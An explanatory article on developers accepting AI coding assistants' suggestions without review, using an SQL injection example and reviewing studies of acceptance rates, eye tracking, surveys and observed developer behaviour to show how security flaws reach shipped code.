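# Developers accepting AI code suggestions without review, and the security consequences

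## How a code suggestion becomes running software

AI coding assistants are programs that write source code for software developers. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code are examples, and all three run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code. A *suggestion* is code that an assistant proposes and a developer can use, change or reject. *Acceptance* means adding the suggestion to the code, whether or not the developer has read it. *Review* means reading code to judge whether it is correct and safe, as distinct from running it to see whether it works.

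Code can work and still contain a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what its owner did not intend. Reviewing a suggestion takes longer than accepting it, so developers are tempted to skip the review. How much this harms security depends on how often assistants suggest flawed code, how often developers accept it, and what happens to the code afterwards.

### Completion, chat and agent

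An *inline completion* is a suggestion that appears at the cursor while the developer types. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot shows it as dimmed "ghost text" that may finish the current line or fill in a whole block. Pressing Tab accepts the whole suggestion, whatever its length, and pressing Escape dismisses it. Other commands accept only the next word or line. The editor's documentation advises developers to run the relevant tests before relying on accepted code, but the editor does not enforce this.

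In a chat, the developer describes what they need in ordinary language and the assistant answers with code. The developer accepts the code by moving it into the project. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, counted an answer as accepted when a participant copied it into the main editor. Acceptance is less clear-cut in a chat than when a developer presses Tab, because they may rewrite half of what they paste, or read the answer and type their own version.

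A *coding agent* edits files and runs commands over many steps, asking for approval at some of them or none. The developer can accept its work at two points. First, a *permission prompt* may ask the developer to approve an edit or command before the agent carries it out. The settings in VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* range from requiring confirmation for anything the developer has not approved in advance to requiring no confirmation. Afterwards, the developer decides whether to keep the result. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the editor saves Copilot's pending edits to disk before the developer reviews them, so the application and its tests run with the new code before anyone has pressed "Keep". Pressing "Keep" clears the "pending" mark but does not commit the change (record it in the project's history). Files that the agent changed through terminal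 commands do not appear among the pending edits. An agent that works in the cloud instead produces a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase that someone must merge.

So an inline completion does nothing until the developer acts, while an agent's code may already have run when the developer gets to it.

Some developers accept AI-written code without reading it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term *vibe coding* in a post on X in February 2025, according to Communications of the ACM. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote, referring to the displays that show which lines have changed. He was describing throwaway weekend projects. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines the term as building software with a language model without reviewing the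 code it writes, and he objects to stretching it to cover all programming with AI. In his view, a developer who reviews the code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else is just developing software.

A year later, Willison (2026) found that distinction harder to maintain. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he admitted that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production systems. This is one experienced developer's account of his own habits, and he was uneasy about them. As an example of a job he trusted Claude Code to get right, he gave a web endpoint that runs a database query. That trust will often be justified, but database queries can also contain SQL injection, an old and very common vulnerability.

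### A query that works and is not safe

Many web applications keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. GitHub lists database queries among the things Copilot can help to write. Suppose a school has a table named STUDENTS, and a developer wants a function that looks up a student by name. An assistant might propose this line of JavaScript:

```
db.query("SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE NAME = '" + name + "'")
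```

The plus signs join three pieces of text into one command. If a visitor types Ada, the database receives `SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE NAME = 'Ada'` and returns Ada's record. The developer tries a few more names, perhaps including one that is not in the table, and gets the right answer each time. The code is *functionally correct*, meaning it performs the requested task on ordinary inputs.

Now a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The same line of code produces a different command:

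```
SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE NAME = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the text that the developer had opened, and everything after it becomes part of the command. Because 1 equals 1 for every row, the database returns every student's records. Other inputs can draw on other tables and, depending on the database and its settings, alter or delete data. This attack is called *SQL injection*. The flaw behind it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software flaw. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database interprets the user's input as SQL when it should treat it as data.

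The remedy is a *parameterised* query:

```
db.query("SELECT * FROM STUDENTS WHERE NAME = ?", [name])
```

The question mark holds a place in the command, and the program supplies the name separately. Whatever the visitor types fills that place without changing the structure of the command. The database looks for a student whose name is exactly `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

The two versions behave identically on nearly every name the developer is likely to try. The name O'Brien is an exception, because its apostrophe causes an error in the first version. The developer would be lucky to test such a name, and a hurried developer could still fix the error for apostrophes in names without noticing the larger problem behind it.

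### Chances to catch the flaw

A vulnerability is easiest to catch before the developer accepts the suggestion. A developer who knows about SQL injection will spot a query built by joining strings in a second or two, but one who has never heard of it can read every character and see nothing wrong. For agents, VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* recommends inspecting the diff before committing, merging or opening a pull request, and warns that generated code can look correct and still contain bugs.

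The query then goes through automated tests, which it passes unless someone included a hostile input. Willison has his agents add tests to the endpoints they build. Those tests are good evidence that an endpoint returns the right records, but only weak evidence about what an attacker could get out of it.

*Static analysis*, the automatic inspection of code for known flaw patterns without running it, suits this example because text joined into a database command is such a pattern. Jost and colleagues had two researchers examine every program in their study by hand, then ran two scanners, Bandit and SonarQube, to check that the reviewers had missed nothing. Scanners are less effective at finding design flaws. Perry and colleagues point to an earlier secure-programming contest in which vulnerabilities came more often from misunderstood security concepts than from the implementation mistakes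 that such tools mostly look for. If the school's website shows any student's record to anyone who asks, the records are exposed even when the query is correctly parameterised.

On a team, a colleague may then read the pull request. This check also depends on human attention, and assistants increase the amount of code to read. Willison asks what else breaks when a developer goes from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000.

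The last checks happen around deployment. A security team can test a running copy of the application with malicious inputs, or give the application a database account with read-only access to one table. The restricted account doesn't fix the flaw, but it limits what an attacker can gain from it.

Few projects have all of these. A person working alone who publishes straight from the editor may have only the first, in which case accepting the suggestion is the last decision anyone makes about the code.

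### The chain as a formula

The steps multiply:

**flaws shipped = suggestions × P(flawed) × P(accepted given flawed) × P(missed later)**

P(flawed) is the share of suggestions that contain a vulnerability. P(accepted given flawed) is the share of those that developers accept, and P(missed later) is the share of accepted flaws that get past every later check. For simplicity, each flawed suggestion counts as one flaw.

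As a hypothetical example of the formula, suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 300 are flawed. If developers accept flawed and sound suggestions at the same 30% rate, 90 flawed suggestions enter the code. If later checks catch half of those, 45 flaws ship.

If the developers review with some care, they still accept 30% of the 700 sound suggestions, which is 210, but only 10% of the flawed ones, which is 30. Later checks again catch half of the accepted flaws, so 15 ship, two thirds fewer than before. The *acceptance rate*, accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown, falls from 300 in 1,000 (30%) to 240 in 1,000 (24%). A manager watching a dashboard could easily attribute that drop to a new project or a different programming language.

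The trouble is that the acceptance rate averages over two groups of suggestions:

**acceptance rate = P(flawed) × P(accepted given flawed) + P(sound) × P(accepted given sound)**

An acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the accepted suggestions were flawed. If developers accept exactly 30% of the same 1,000 suggestions, all 300 could be sound, in which case no flaws ship. They could also be the 300 flawed suggestions, in which case 150 flaws ship. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range between them shows how little an acceptance rate reveals about review.

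The formula also leaves out the flaws developers would have written without an assistant. A developer who rejects a suggestion still has to write the function, and may write the same flaw by hand. The number of flaws shipped through suggestions therefore doesn't show whether an assistant makes software less secure on balance. Measuring the net effect requires a comparison group of developers working without one.

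Researchers can study AI code suggestions better than most other AI advice. When a patient asks a chatbot about a medicine, there is seldom a record of whether they took it, and the effect may be hard to trace. A code editor can store the suggestion word for word along with the keystroke that accepted it, and researchers can run, scan and attack the resulting program. Perry and colleagues logged every query to the assistant, every response, the number of acceptances and the final code, and also recorded participants' screens. But a keystroke log doesn't record whether the developer read the code before accepting it.

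Different research methods therefore estimate different terms. Tests of model output estimate P(flawed), the probability that a suggestion is flawed, and usage logs give the overall acceptance rate. Observation and surveys provide evidence of how carefully developers read suggestions. Controlled experiments compare code finished with and without an assistant, and studies of published code examine the flaws that remain.

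### The Stack Overflow precedent

Long before AI assistants existed, developers were pasting in code they had not written, much of it from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), a large study cited by Perry and colleagues, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected the site's security-related Android snippets and trained a classifier that marked 1,161 of 3,834 distinct snippets as insecure. Of the 1.3 million free Android apps they then searched, 15.4% contained security-related snippets from the site, and 97.9% of that group contained at least one insecure snippet.

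One snippet accounts for most of the second percentage. It appeared in 180,388 apps, more than nine in ten of those with any insecure snippet. It disables the check that an app is talking to the right server, which lets an attacker on the network intercept the connection. Commenters on Stack Overflow had posted warnings about it. In general, insecure snippets with warnings went into more apps than those without, so the warnings evidently did not deter developers. Fischer and colleagues concede that they cannot fully prove the code came from Stack Overflow, since it could have been copied to both the site and the apps from a third source, though they think this unlikely.

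An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave four programming tasks to 54 Android developers, most of them students, and assigned each developer to one of four groups. The first group could use only Stack Overflow, the second only the official Android documentation, the third only two books, and the fourth any source. The instructions did not mention security, and participants had 20 to 30 minutes per task.

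The Stack Overflow group produced working solutions to 67% of its tasks, against 40% for the group with the official documentation. Of the working solutions, 51.4% were secure in the Stack Overflow group and 85.7% in the documentation group. The percentages imply that the groups attempted about the same number of tasks. Each group produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that were working but insecure, and the documentation group only 3. On these tasks, ready-made code added insecure programs that ran, where the documentation group mostly had programs that did not run. Developers do more work on a program that fails before they ship it, but may well ship a running one unchanged.

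The participants who could use any source spent some of their time reading the official documentation. As the time limit approached, they often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow.

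## How often developers accept suggestions

In most published data, developers accept between a fifth and a third of the inline completions an assistant shows them. Most of these figures come from companies that sell assistants or have given them to their own staff, since those companies hold the usage logs.

### Rates from 2022 to 2026

Acceptance rates are usually compared with GitHub Copilot's in early 2022. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou et al., 2022), whose eight authors all worked for GitHub, matched survey answers from 2,047 users of Copilot's free technical preview with four weeks of usage logs. For the average user, Copilot identified 13,085 moments when a suggestion might be appropriate and showed one at 1,872 of them. The user accepted 504, or 27% of those shown.

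Meta rolled out an internal assistant called CodeCompose in 2023. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's engineers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions.

The outlier is Ansible Lightspeed, a Red Hat and IBM service for writing Ansible, a language that automates IT administration. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) found that users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions. The rate was 49.1% when suggestions that users then deleted or largely rewrote were not counted as accepted. Part of the gap between Lightspeed and the other tools probably comes from how suggestions appear. Lightspeed users ask for code by describing a task in words and pressing Enter, whereas Copilot offers suggestions unasked when the user pauses typing. Sahoo and colleagues also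 excluded people who never returned after their first day, nearly two thirds of those who tried the service.

Developers at ZoomInfo, a business data company, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions over 26 days in late 2024, according to *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025). The company began giving its developers Copilot in September 2023. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports an acceptance rate of about 30% among developers at the consultancy Accenture, from a study GitHub carried out with the firm.

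In January 2026, the acceptance rate was still in the same range at JetBrains, a maker of code editors. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JetBrains users accept about 30% of the completions they see. The paper's test data for four programming languages contain 2.2 to 2.5 refusals for every acceptance, or an acceptance rate of 29% to 31%.

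| Tool | Source | Developers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Ziegler and colleagues | 2,047 | Accepted suggestions out of all shown | 27% |
| CodeCompose | Murali and colleagues | 16,000 | The same, ignoring suggestions on screen for under 750 milliseconds | 22% |
| Ansible Lightspeed | Sahoo and colleagues | 3,910 | Accepted, not deleted, less than half edited, key parts unchanged | 49.1% |
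| GitHub Copilot at ZoomInfo | Bakal and colleagues | over 400 | Accepted suggestions out of all shown; partial acceptance counts in full | 33% |
| JetBrains cloud completion | de Moor and colleagues | 4,200 to 12,500 per language | Accepted suggestions out of all shown | about 30% |

The acceptance rate for general-purpose assistants barely changed between 2022 and 2026, even though language models improved greatly. Bakal and colleagues noticed that their figure closely matched those from other companies using other tools, but could not explain why. The comparison is loose because the users and products differ. Still, if developers rejected most suggestions because the code was poor, we would expect better models to have raised the rate.

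### What counts as accepted

CodeCompose's acceptance rate excludes suggestions shown for less than 750 milliseconds, so that it counts only those developers had a chance to see. Few people accept a suggestion that quickly, so this rule can greatly reduce the number of suggestions counted but barely changes the number accepted. If an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions, and the developer accepts 220 and types past another 200 almost at once, excluding those 200 raises the rate from 22% to 27.5%. A developer can notice a suggestion in 750 milliseconds but can hardly review several lines for security in that time.

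Acceptance rates also vary with the length of the suggestion, though not always in the same direction. Developers accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of multi-line ones from Google's internal tool, according to figures that Sahoo and colleagues collected. At ZoomInfo, developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so accepted suggestions were on average about 40% shorter than the full set shown.

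Developers can also change or delete a suggestion after accepting it. Lightspeed's users initially accepted 40,938 suggestions. They left 24,811 of these as they were and made small edits to another 5,672, and these two groups make up the 49.1%. They rewrote at least half of each of another 2,713 suggestions, and in 306 otherwise lightly edited cases they replaced the module, the part of an Ansible task that determines what it does. They deleted the remaining 7,436, or 18% of the total. One explanation Sahoo and colleagues offer is that grey preview text is hard to read, so people press Tab to accept the suggestion and only then review it.

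Copilot's logs show similar reworking. Ten minutes after acceptance, 48% of the suggestions in Ziegler and colleagues' data were unchanged and 76% were mostly unchanged, with less than a third of their text edited. Some of the edits may have removed vulnerabilities, but most were presumably ordinary changes, such as renaming a variable. The figures do not distinguish between the two.

### Equal rates, unequal amounts of code

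An acceptance rate gives one line the same weight as twenty. Imagine two assistants that each show a developer 100 suggestions in a day, of which the developer accepts 25. Assistant A suggests single lines of 40 characters and assistant B suggests blocks of 200 characters. If the day's finished code runs to 10,000 characters and the developer keeps everything they accepted, then:

- assistant A wrote 25 × 40 = 1,000 characters, or 10% of the code;
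- assistant B wrote 25 × 200 = 5,000 characters, or 50% of the code.

Both have an acceptance rate of 25%.

A higher acceptance rate does not always mean that a tool contributes a larger share of the code. Meta's engineers accepted 22% of CodeCompose's suggestions, which accounted for 8% of the characters they typed, excluding large pastes. Google's acceptance rates were higher, but Murali and colleagues cite a figure of only 3% for its tool's share of the code. Within Meta, engineers accepted 22% of suggestions in Python and 21% in C, yet CodeCompose supplied 8% of the Python and 12% of the C, though the C data came from only 201 people.

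CodeCompose at first suggested only single lines. Meta later added multi-line suggestions, and *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, 2024) reports that these made up 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of the characters accepted. On average, a multi-line suggestion therefore yielded nearly four times as many accepted characters as a single-line one. The share of keystrokes the tool saved rose from 9% to 17%.

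The amount of code developers accept matters for security, as well as how often they accept it. A ten-line block has more room for a vulnerability than half a line and takes longer to check, but developers can accept either with a single press of Tab.

### Why companies track the rate

Ziegler and colleagues wanted a measurement that would reflect how productive developers felt. They asked users how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot," then averaged the answers into a score and compared it with dozens of measurements from the logs. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.24. The researchers were surprised that it correlated more strongly than measures of how much accepted code survived. In hindsight, they reasoned that a rough suggestion can be a useful template even if the developer rewrites it.

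A correlation of 0.24 is weak, with acceptance rate accounting for about 6% of the variation in the scores. The result was still influential. ZoomInfo adopted the measure on GitHub's recommendation, and *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) treats a rise in acceptance over users' first months with Copilot as a sign that the tool's effect on productivity is growing.

Feeling productive is also different from saving time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed way to measure productivity with these tools, and lists acceptance rate among the measures in use. None of Ziegler and colleagues' 12 statements mentions security. The closest is a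 claim that code written with Copilot is better than what the user would have written alone.

### What happens when the rate becomes a target

Ziegler and colleagues warned against relying on the acceptance rate alone. If a tool split each suggestion in half and showed the halves one after the other, many single acceptances would become two, and the rate would probably rise without helping the developer.

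Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested whether optimising for acceptance would favour fragments of code over complete solutions. They trained a model on logs from Copilot users at Microsoft to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They then used the model to score every opening portion of the known correct solutions to 164 Python exercises, from the first *token* (a word, symbol or piece of one) up to the whole text. Ideally, the complete solution would score highest.

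When the model was given only the description of the exercise, the lengths it scored highest were spread evenly between very short and complete. When the prompt also contained one or more lines of the solution, as it usually would when someone is partway through writing a function, the top-scoring portion fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the 164 exercises. For at least 40, it was a single token. The experiment is only suggestive, because the model was trained only on suggestions Copilot had shown, which may already have been short.

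It is unclear whether shorter suggestions would be worse for security. They are easier to read, but a flaw can be spread across several of them. For example, one suggestion might supply the text of an SQL query and the next might add the visitor's input to it.

A company can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions, even if the assistant's code stays the same. Programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' test data accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The researchers calculated that the rate would have been 45.6% if a filter had hidden the 52.9% of suggestions that looked least promising, though they expected this to be an overestimate. Simple subtraction using the same figures gives 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, the filter would hide 52.9, of which programmers would have accepted 4.6. That leaves 17.9 acceptances out of 47.1 suggestions.

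Filtering suggestions also raised acceptance rates in two live trials. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that used signals such as typing speed, but not the code itself, to decide whether to request a suggestion. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, but only nine developers used the tool regularly, and the study compared periods before and after the change, so other causes are possible. At JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues assigned users to groups with and without a filter. The filter increased acceptance rates by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completion fell by 10% to 14%, but the fall was not statistically significant with groups of 62 to 151 users.

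Hiding unwanted suggestions may well be good for developers, since each one costs them attention. Mozannar and colleagues express this as a threshold. Under their assumptions, a suggestion is not worth showing if the probability that the programmer will accept it is below

**P\* = (time to verify + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code after refusing − time to edit it after accepting)**

Suppose a programmer waits 1 second for a suggestion, takes 5 seconds to verify it, and would spend 10 seconds editing it or 40 seconds writing the code by hand. The threshold is then (1 + 5)/(40 − 10), or 20%. If the programmer only glances at the suggestion for 2 seconds, the threshold drops to 10%, and more suggestions appear worth showing. The formula includes only time, not vulnerabilities discovered later, so a programmer who skips the security check looks faster.

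### What the logs leave out

Developers refuse at least two out of three suggestions from most inline completion tools. This suggests that they don't accept whatever appears, but not necessarily that they check suggestions for security. A developer refuses a suggestion just by typing on, and may do so for any number of reasons. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) groups these reasons into two kinds, that the suggestion was poor or that the developer did not want one at that moment. For example, a developer who wants to look up students by number will refuse a query that looks them up by name, whether or not it is open to SQL injection.

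Whether programmers accept a suggestion depends heavily on what they are doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time from the logs alone and 83.6% of the time with the labels added. Ordinary logs contain no such labels, so they don't show whether a programmer spent the time before responding to a suggestion reading it, thinking about something else or looking at documentation.

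Differences in acceptance rates may not reflect how carefully developers review suggestions. Acceptance was higher at weekends both at ZoomInfo and among Copilot's American users, but Ziegler and colleagues found that the day itself mattered very little. People who normally coded on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend, which doesn't fit the idea that relaxed developers are less careful. ZoomInfo's developers also accepted fewer suggestions in SQL than in the main programming languages. Caution about injection may not explain this, because the rates were also lower for HTML, CSS and JSON, where injection into database commands isn't a concern.

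ZoomInfo required participants to complete internal training in security code review before its two-week trial in 2023. After the trial, 72 of them rated their confidence in assessing vulnerabilities at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Bakal and colleagues did not test whether that confidence was justified.

Finding out whether developers refuse flawed suggestions more often than sound ones would require checking both accepted and refused suggestions for vulnerabilities. The Copilot logs that Mozannar and colleagues used would allow this comparison because they include the text of each suggestion. However, an insecure approach can still reach the code through a refused suggestion. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi note that a suggestion with the wrong details may still remind a developer of the function they were looking for.

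## How closely developers check what they accept

Logs don't record what developers read before accepting a suggestion, so researchers have watched programmers at work, tracked their eye movements and asked them about their habits. Most of the evidence suggests that developers check whether a suggestion fits what they had in mind and whether it runs, but look for security flaws much less often.

### Watching programmers read

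Eye trackers measure attention through *fixations*, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) used eye tracking to compare working with Copilot to *pair programming*, in which one person (the driver) types while another (the navigator) watches for mistakes. Twenty-one computer science students worked on a text version of the game Minesweeper, each spending 20 minutes with Copilot, 10 as a driver and 10 as a navigator, in random order. Fifteen produced usable eye data.

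The students gave each token of code less attention when they worked with Copilot. They fixated on a token 2.10 times on average, compared with 2.38 times as driver and 2.33 as navigator. They looked at each token for an average of 585 milliseconds in total, 16% less than as driver and 12% less than as navigator. Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection. Five programmers rated samples of the code without knowing its origin, and their ratings showed no significant difference in readability, so easier code probably doesn't explain the drop in attention.

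However, these averages cover whole sessions, so the Copilot figure includes code the students typed themselves. The students tended to produce more code with Copilot, about 19 lines compared with 11 as driver and 15 as navigator in the same amount of time, though the difference was not statistically significant by the paper's threshold. With more code to look at in the same time, attention per token would fall somewhat even if nobody had become complacent. The study didn't test whether lower attention led the students to miss errors.

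In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) looked at what programmers check for. They observed 20 people, 15 of them from academia, who talked through their work with Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes. They distinguished two ways of working. In *acceleration*, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to type it faster. In *exploration*, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find options.

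Programmers in acceleration mode checked suggestions by looking for the function names, keywords and control structures (such as loops and conditions) they expected, which Barke and colleagues call "pattern matching". One participant immediately rejected a suggestion that used a loop because they wanted a function that called itself. Another compared each suggestion with a mental picture of the code and trusted closer matches more.

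Pattern matching quickly shows whether a suggestion fits the request, but it is a poor way to find vulnerabilities. A developer who wants to look up a student by name expects a database call, the word SELECT, the STUDENTS table and the variable holding the name. A query built by joining strings contains all of these, but is open to SQL injection. If the developer would have joined the strings by hand, the suggestion looks exactly as they expected.

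Programmers in exploration were more careful. They read code line by line, ran it, consulted documentation and relied on automatic checks in the editor. They spent a total of 249 minutes interacting with Copilot in this mode, compared with 105 in acceleration. But they were often working with libraries they did not know. One participant said Copilot had helped them use an unfamiliar library without really improving their understanding of it. The same person felt confident in one piece of networking code because Copilot's alternative suggestions all called the same function. That is some evidence that the function is the usual choice, but widely used code can still be insecure.

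Reading a suggestion can also make code safer. One participant saw Copilot add a check that two users of a chat program were different people, and said they would probably have forgotten it on a first attempt.

### Accepting first and checking later

Some programmers accept a suggestion before they have properly read it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers labelled their own Copilot sessions. One label, "Deferring Thought For Later", meant accepting a suggestion without completely verifying it but planning to do so later.

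Programmers have practical reasons to accept suggestions before reviewing them. Copilot, like Lightspeed, previewed suggestions in grey text, and accepting one let the programmer read it with the editor's usual colour coding. When Copilot offered code a line at a time, programmers could accept several lines and then judge them together.

A programmer who accepts a suggestion quickly may still check it afterwards. If they accept it after 2 seconds and then spend 20 seconds reading it, a log that measures only the time before acceptance will record 2 seconds of checking instead of 22. Mozannar and colleagues found that their labels nearly doubled the estimated time programmers spent interacting with the assistant. But the deferral label records only an intention to check, and a programmer who moves on to the next function may forget to come back, especially if the program runs.

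### Whether it helps to know that AI wrote the code

Developers may inspect code more carefully if they know an AI wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and repair faults in Copilot's code in three small Java projects. They told only half the participants that the code came from Copilot, and 11 of the other 14 said afterwards that they had not realised.

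The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, against 44.6% for the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They also spent longer with their eyes fixed on the material, about 254 seconds per task against 207, and reported putting in more effort. Several of the other differences in the study were not significant at the usual 5% level.

The bugs in Tang and colleagues' experiment were functional bugs, not security flaws. In one case, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers. All participants were asked to look for bugs, so the experiment measured how well people check code when asked to, not whether they would check it unprompted. Even the informed group left more than 40% of the bugs unfixed.

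Developers who accept a Copilot suggestion already know where it came from, so a warning label would probably be more useful to a colleague who reviews the code or changes it a year later.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can reach more people than laboratory studies, but they depend on honest answers and good memories. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed accounts from 506 researchers who write code, nearly all in the United States. In July and August 2025, each researcher described a recent task they had used an AI tool for and explained how they decided whether its output was acceptable. Many mentioned more than one method.

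| How the researcher checked the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Four in five researchers did not mention reading the code, but some of them may have read it. O'Brien and colleagues counted a method only if the respondent mentioned it, and someone who wrote "I ran it" may have read the code as well. The ranking of methods is more informative than the exact percentages, since it suggests that most people think first of running the code. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, running the code was the only check respondents mentioned. One respondent said they read the code less and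 ran it more as it got longer and more complicated.

More experienced programmers were no more likely to say they had read the code. Researchers who reported more checks were not noticeably more confident in their judgement of the output. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could do the task themselves.

This survey was about correctness, and many of the respondents were analysing data or drawing graphs. An attacker may have no way to reach a script that runs only on a scientist's own computer and reads only that scientist's data. A professional developer who checked code for a public website the same way would be taking a bigger risk.

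In a survey of developers published in January 2026 by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, while 48% said they always checked it before committing it. The other 52% could include developers who occasionally skip a check as well as those who never check. The 48% figure has been misreported as the share of developers who do not check AI code.

The figure for trust is also less dramatic than it sounds, because developers who do not fully trust the assistant include both those who trust it nine times out of ten and those who never do. Sonar benefits commercially from the message that developers distrust AI code but often fail to check it, though that is no reason to dismiss the results. "Checking" could mean anything from a careful review to a quick run, so the 48% cannot be read as the share who review code for security.

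### Why running the code is a weak security check

Running a program shows what it does with the inputs the developer tries, but vulnerabilities usually involve inputs or circumstances the developer has not thought of, as with the student lookup.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, gave professional developers tasks with similar traps. One task was to build a web endpoint that receives a user ID, a display name and a short biography, and updates that user's profile. In one study session, the assistant's code took the ID from the incoming request instead of from the user's login session, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. A developer who tested the endpoint by changing their own biography would not see the flaw.

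In another task, a file-upload function saved every upload under the same temporary name before renaming it. One person uploading one file at a time would notice nothing wrong, but if several people used it at once, their files could get mixed up. A developer running the code would discover either flaw only by thinking to test what a second user could do.

Running code is an especially unreliable check when the aim is to get rid of an error. In O'Brien and colleagues' data, 57 of the 88 debugging accounts mentioned running the code, typically to see whether the original error had gone. But an error can also go away because the new code turns off a security check. For example, if an app fails to connect because it cannot verify the server's identity, code that turns off the verification will remove the error and let the app connect. The insecure Stack Overflow snippet that Fischer and colleagues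 found in many Android apps turned off this verification.

Running code is worthwhile because it quickly catches many ordinary mistakes. It can also catch security flaws if the developer tries hostile inputs, but a developer who knows which ones to try probably already suspects the flaw.

### Comparing what developers say with what they do

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers, none with more than five years' experience. The researchers then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In the interviews, most said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and several described catching specific vulnerabilities in its suggestions.

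In the coding sessions, only two of the 14 participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One immediately noticed that the profile endpoint did not check who was making the change. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained and learned of a type of attack he had not considered. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

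Two out of 14 is a poor estimate of how often professionals catch vulnerabilities at work. The developers had just been discussing security, which may have made them more careful than usual, but nobody was going to deploy the code, which may have made them less careful. One participant said he was satisfied with his result for the study but would not have been in his actual job. The participants also chose between three tasks, so they did not all have the same flaws to find. The result does show that people can talk knowledgeably about security and then fail to check for it within the hour.

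Developers can also misjudge their own work even when they aren't trying to look good. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer. Afterwards, the developers estimated that it had made them 20% quicker.

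The trial by Becker and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask developers to sum up months of work from memory, although it is presumably easier to remember whether you read a piece of code than to estimate how long a task would have taken under other conditions. The researchers also collected screen recordings and labelled 143 hours of them in detail, which gives a much better picture of how developers spend their time.

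The developers in the trial had more reason to check their code, and knew it far better, than a student with 20 minutes to write Minesweeper. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects had high standards, and another developer usually reviewed each change before it was merged. The participants earned $150 an hour, so they lost no money by taking their time.

The observational studies recorded behaviour directly, but with small groups and mostly with early versions of Copilot. Newer assistants can write much more code at once and make fewer obvious mistakes. Both changes could lead developers to read less of the code, though none of these studies tested that. Developers may also be more careful than usual when they are explaining every step to a researcher, or less careful when the code will be thrown away.

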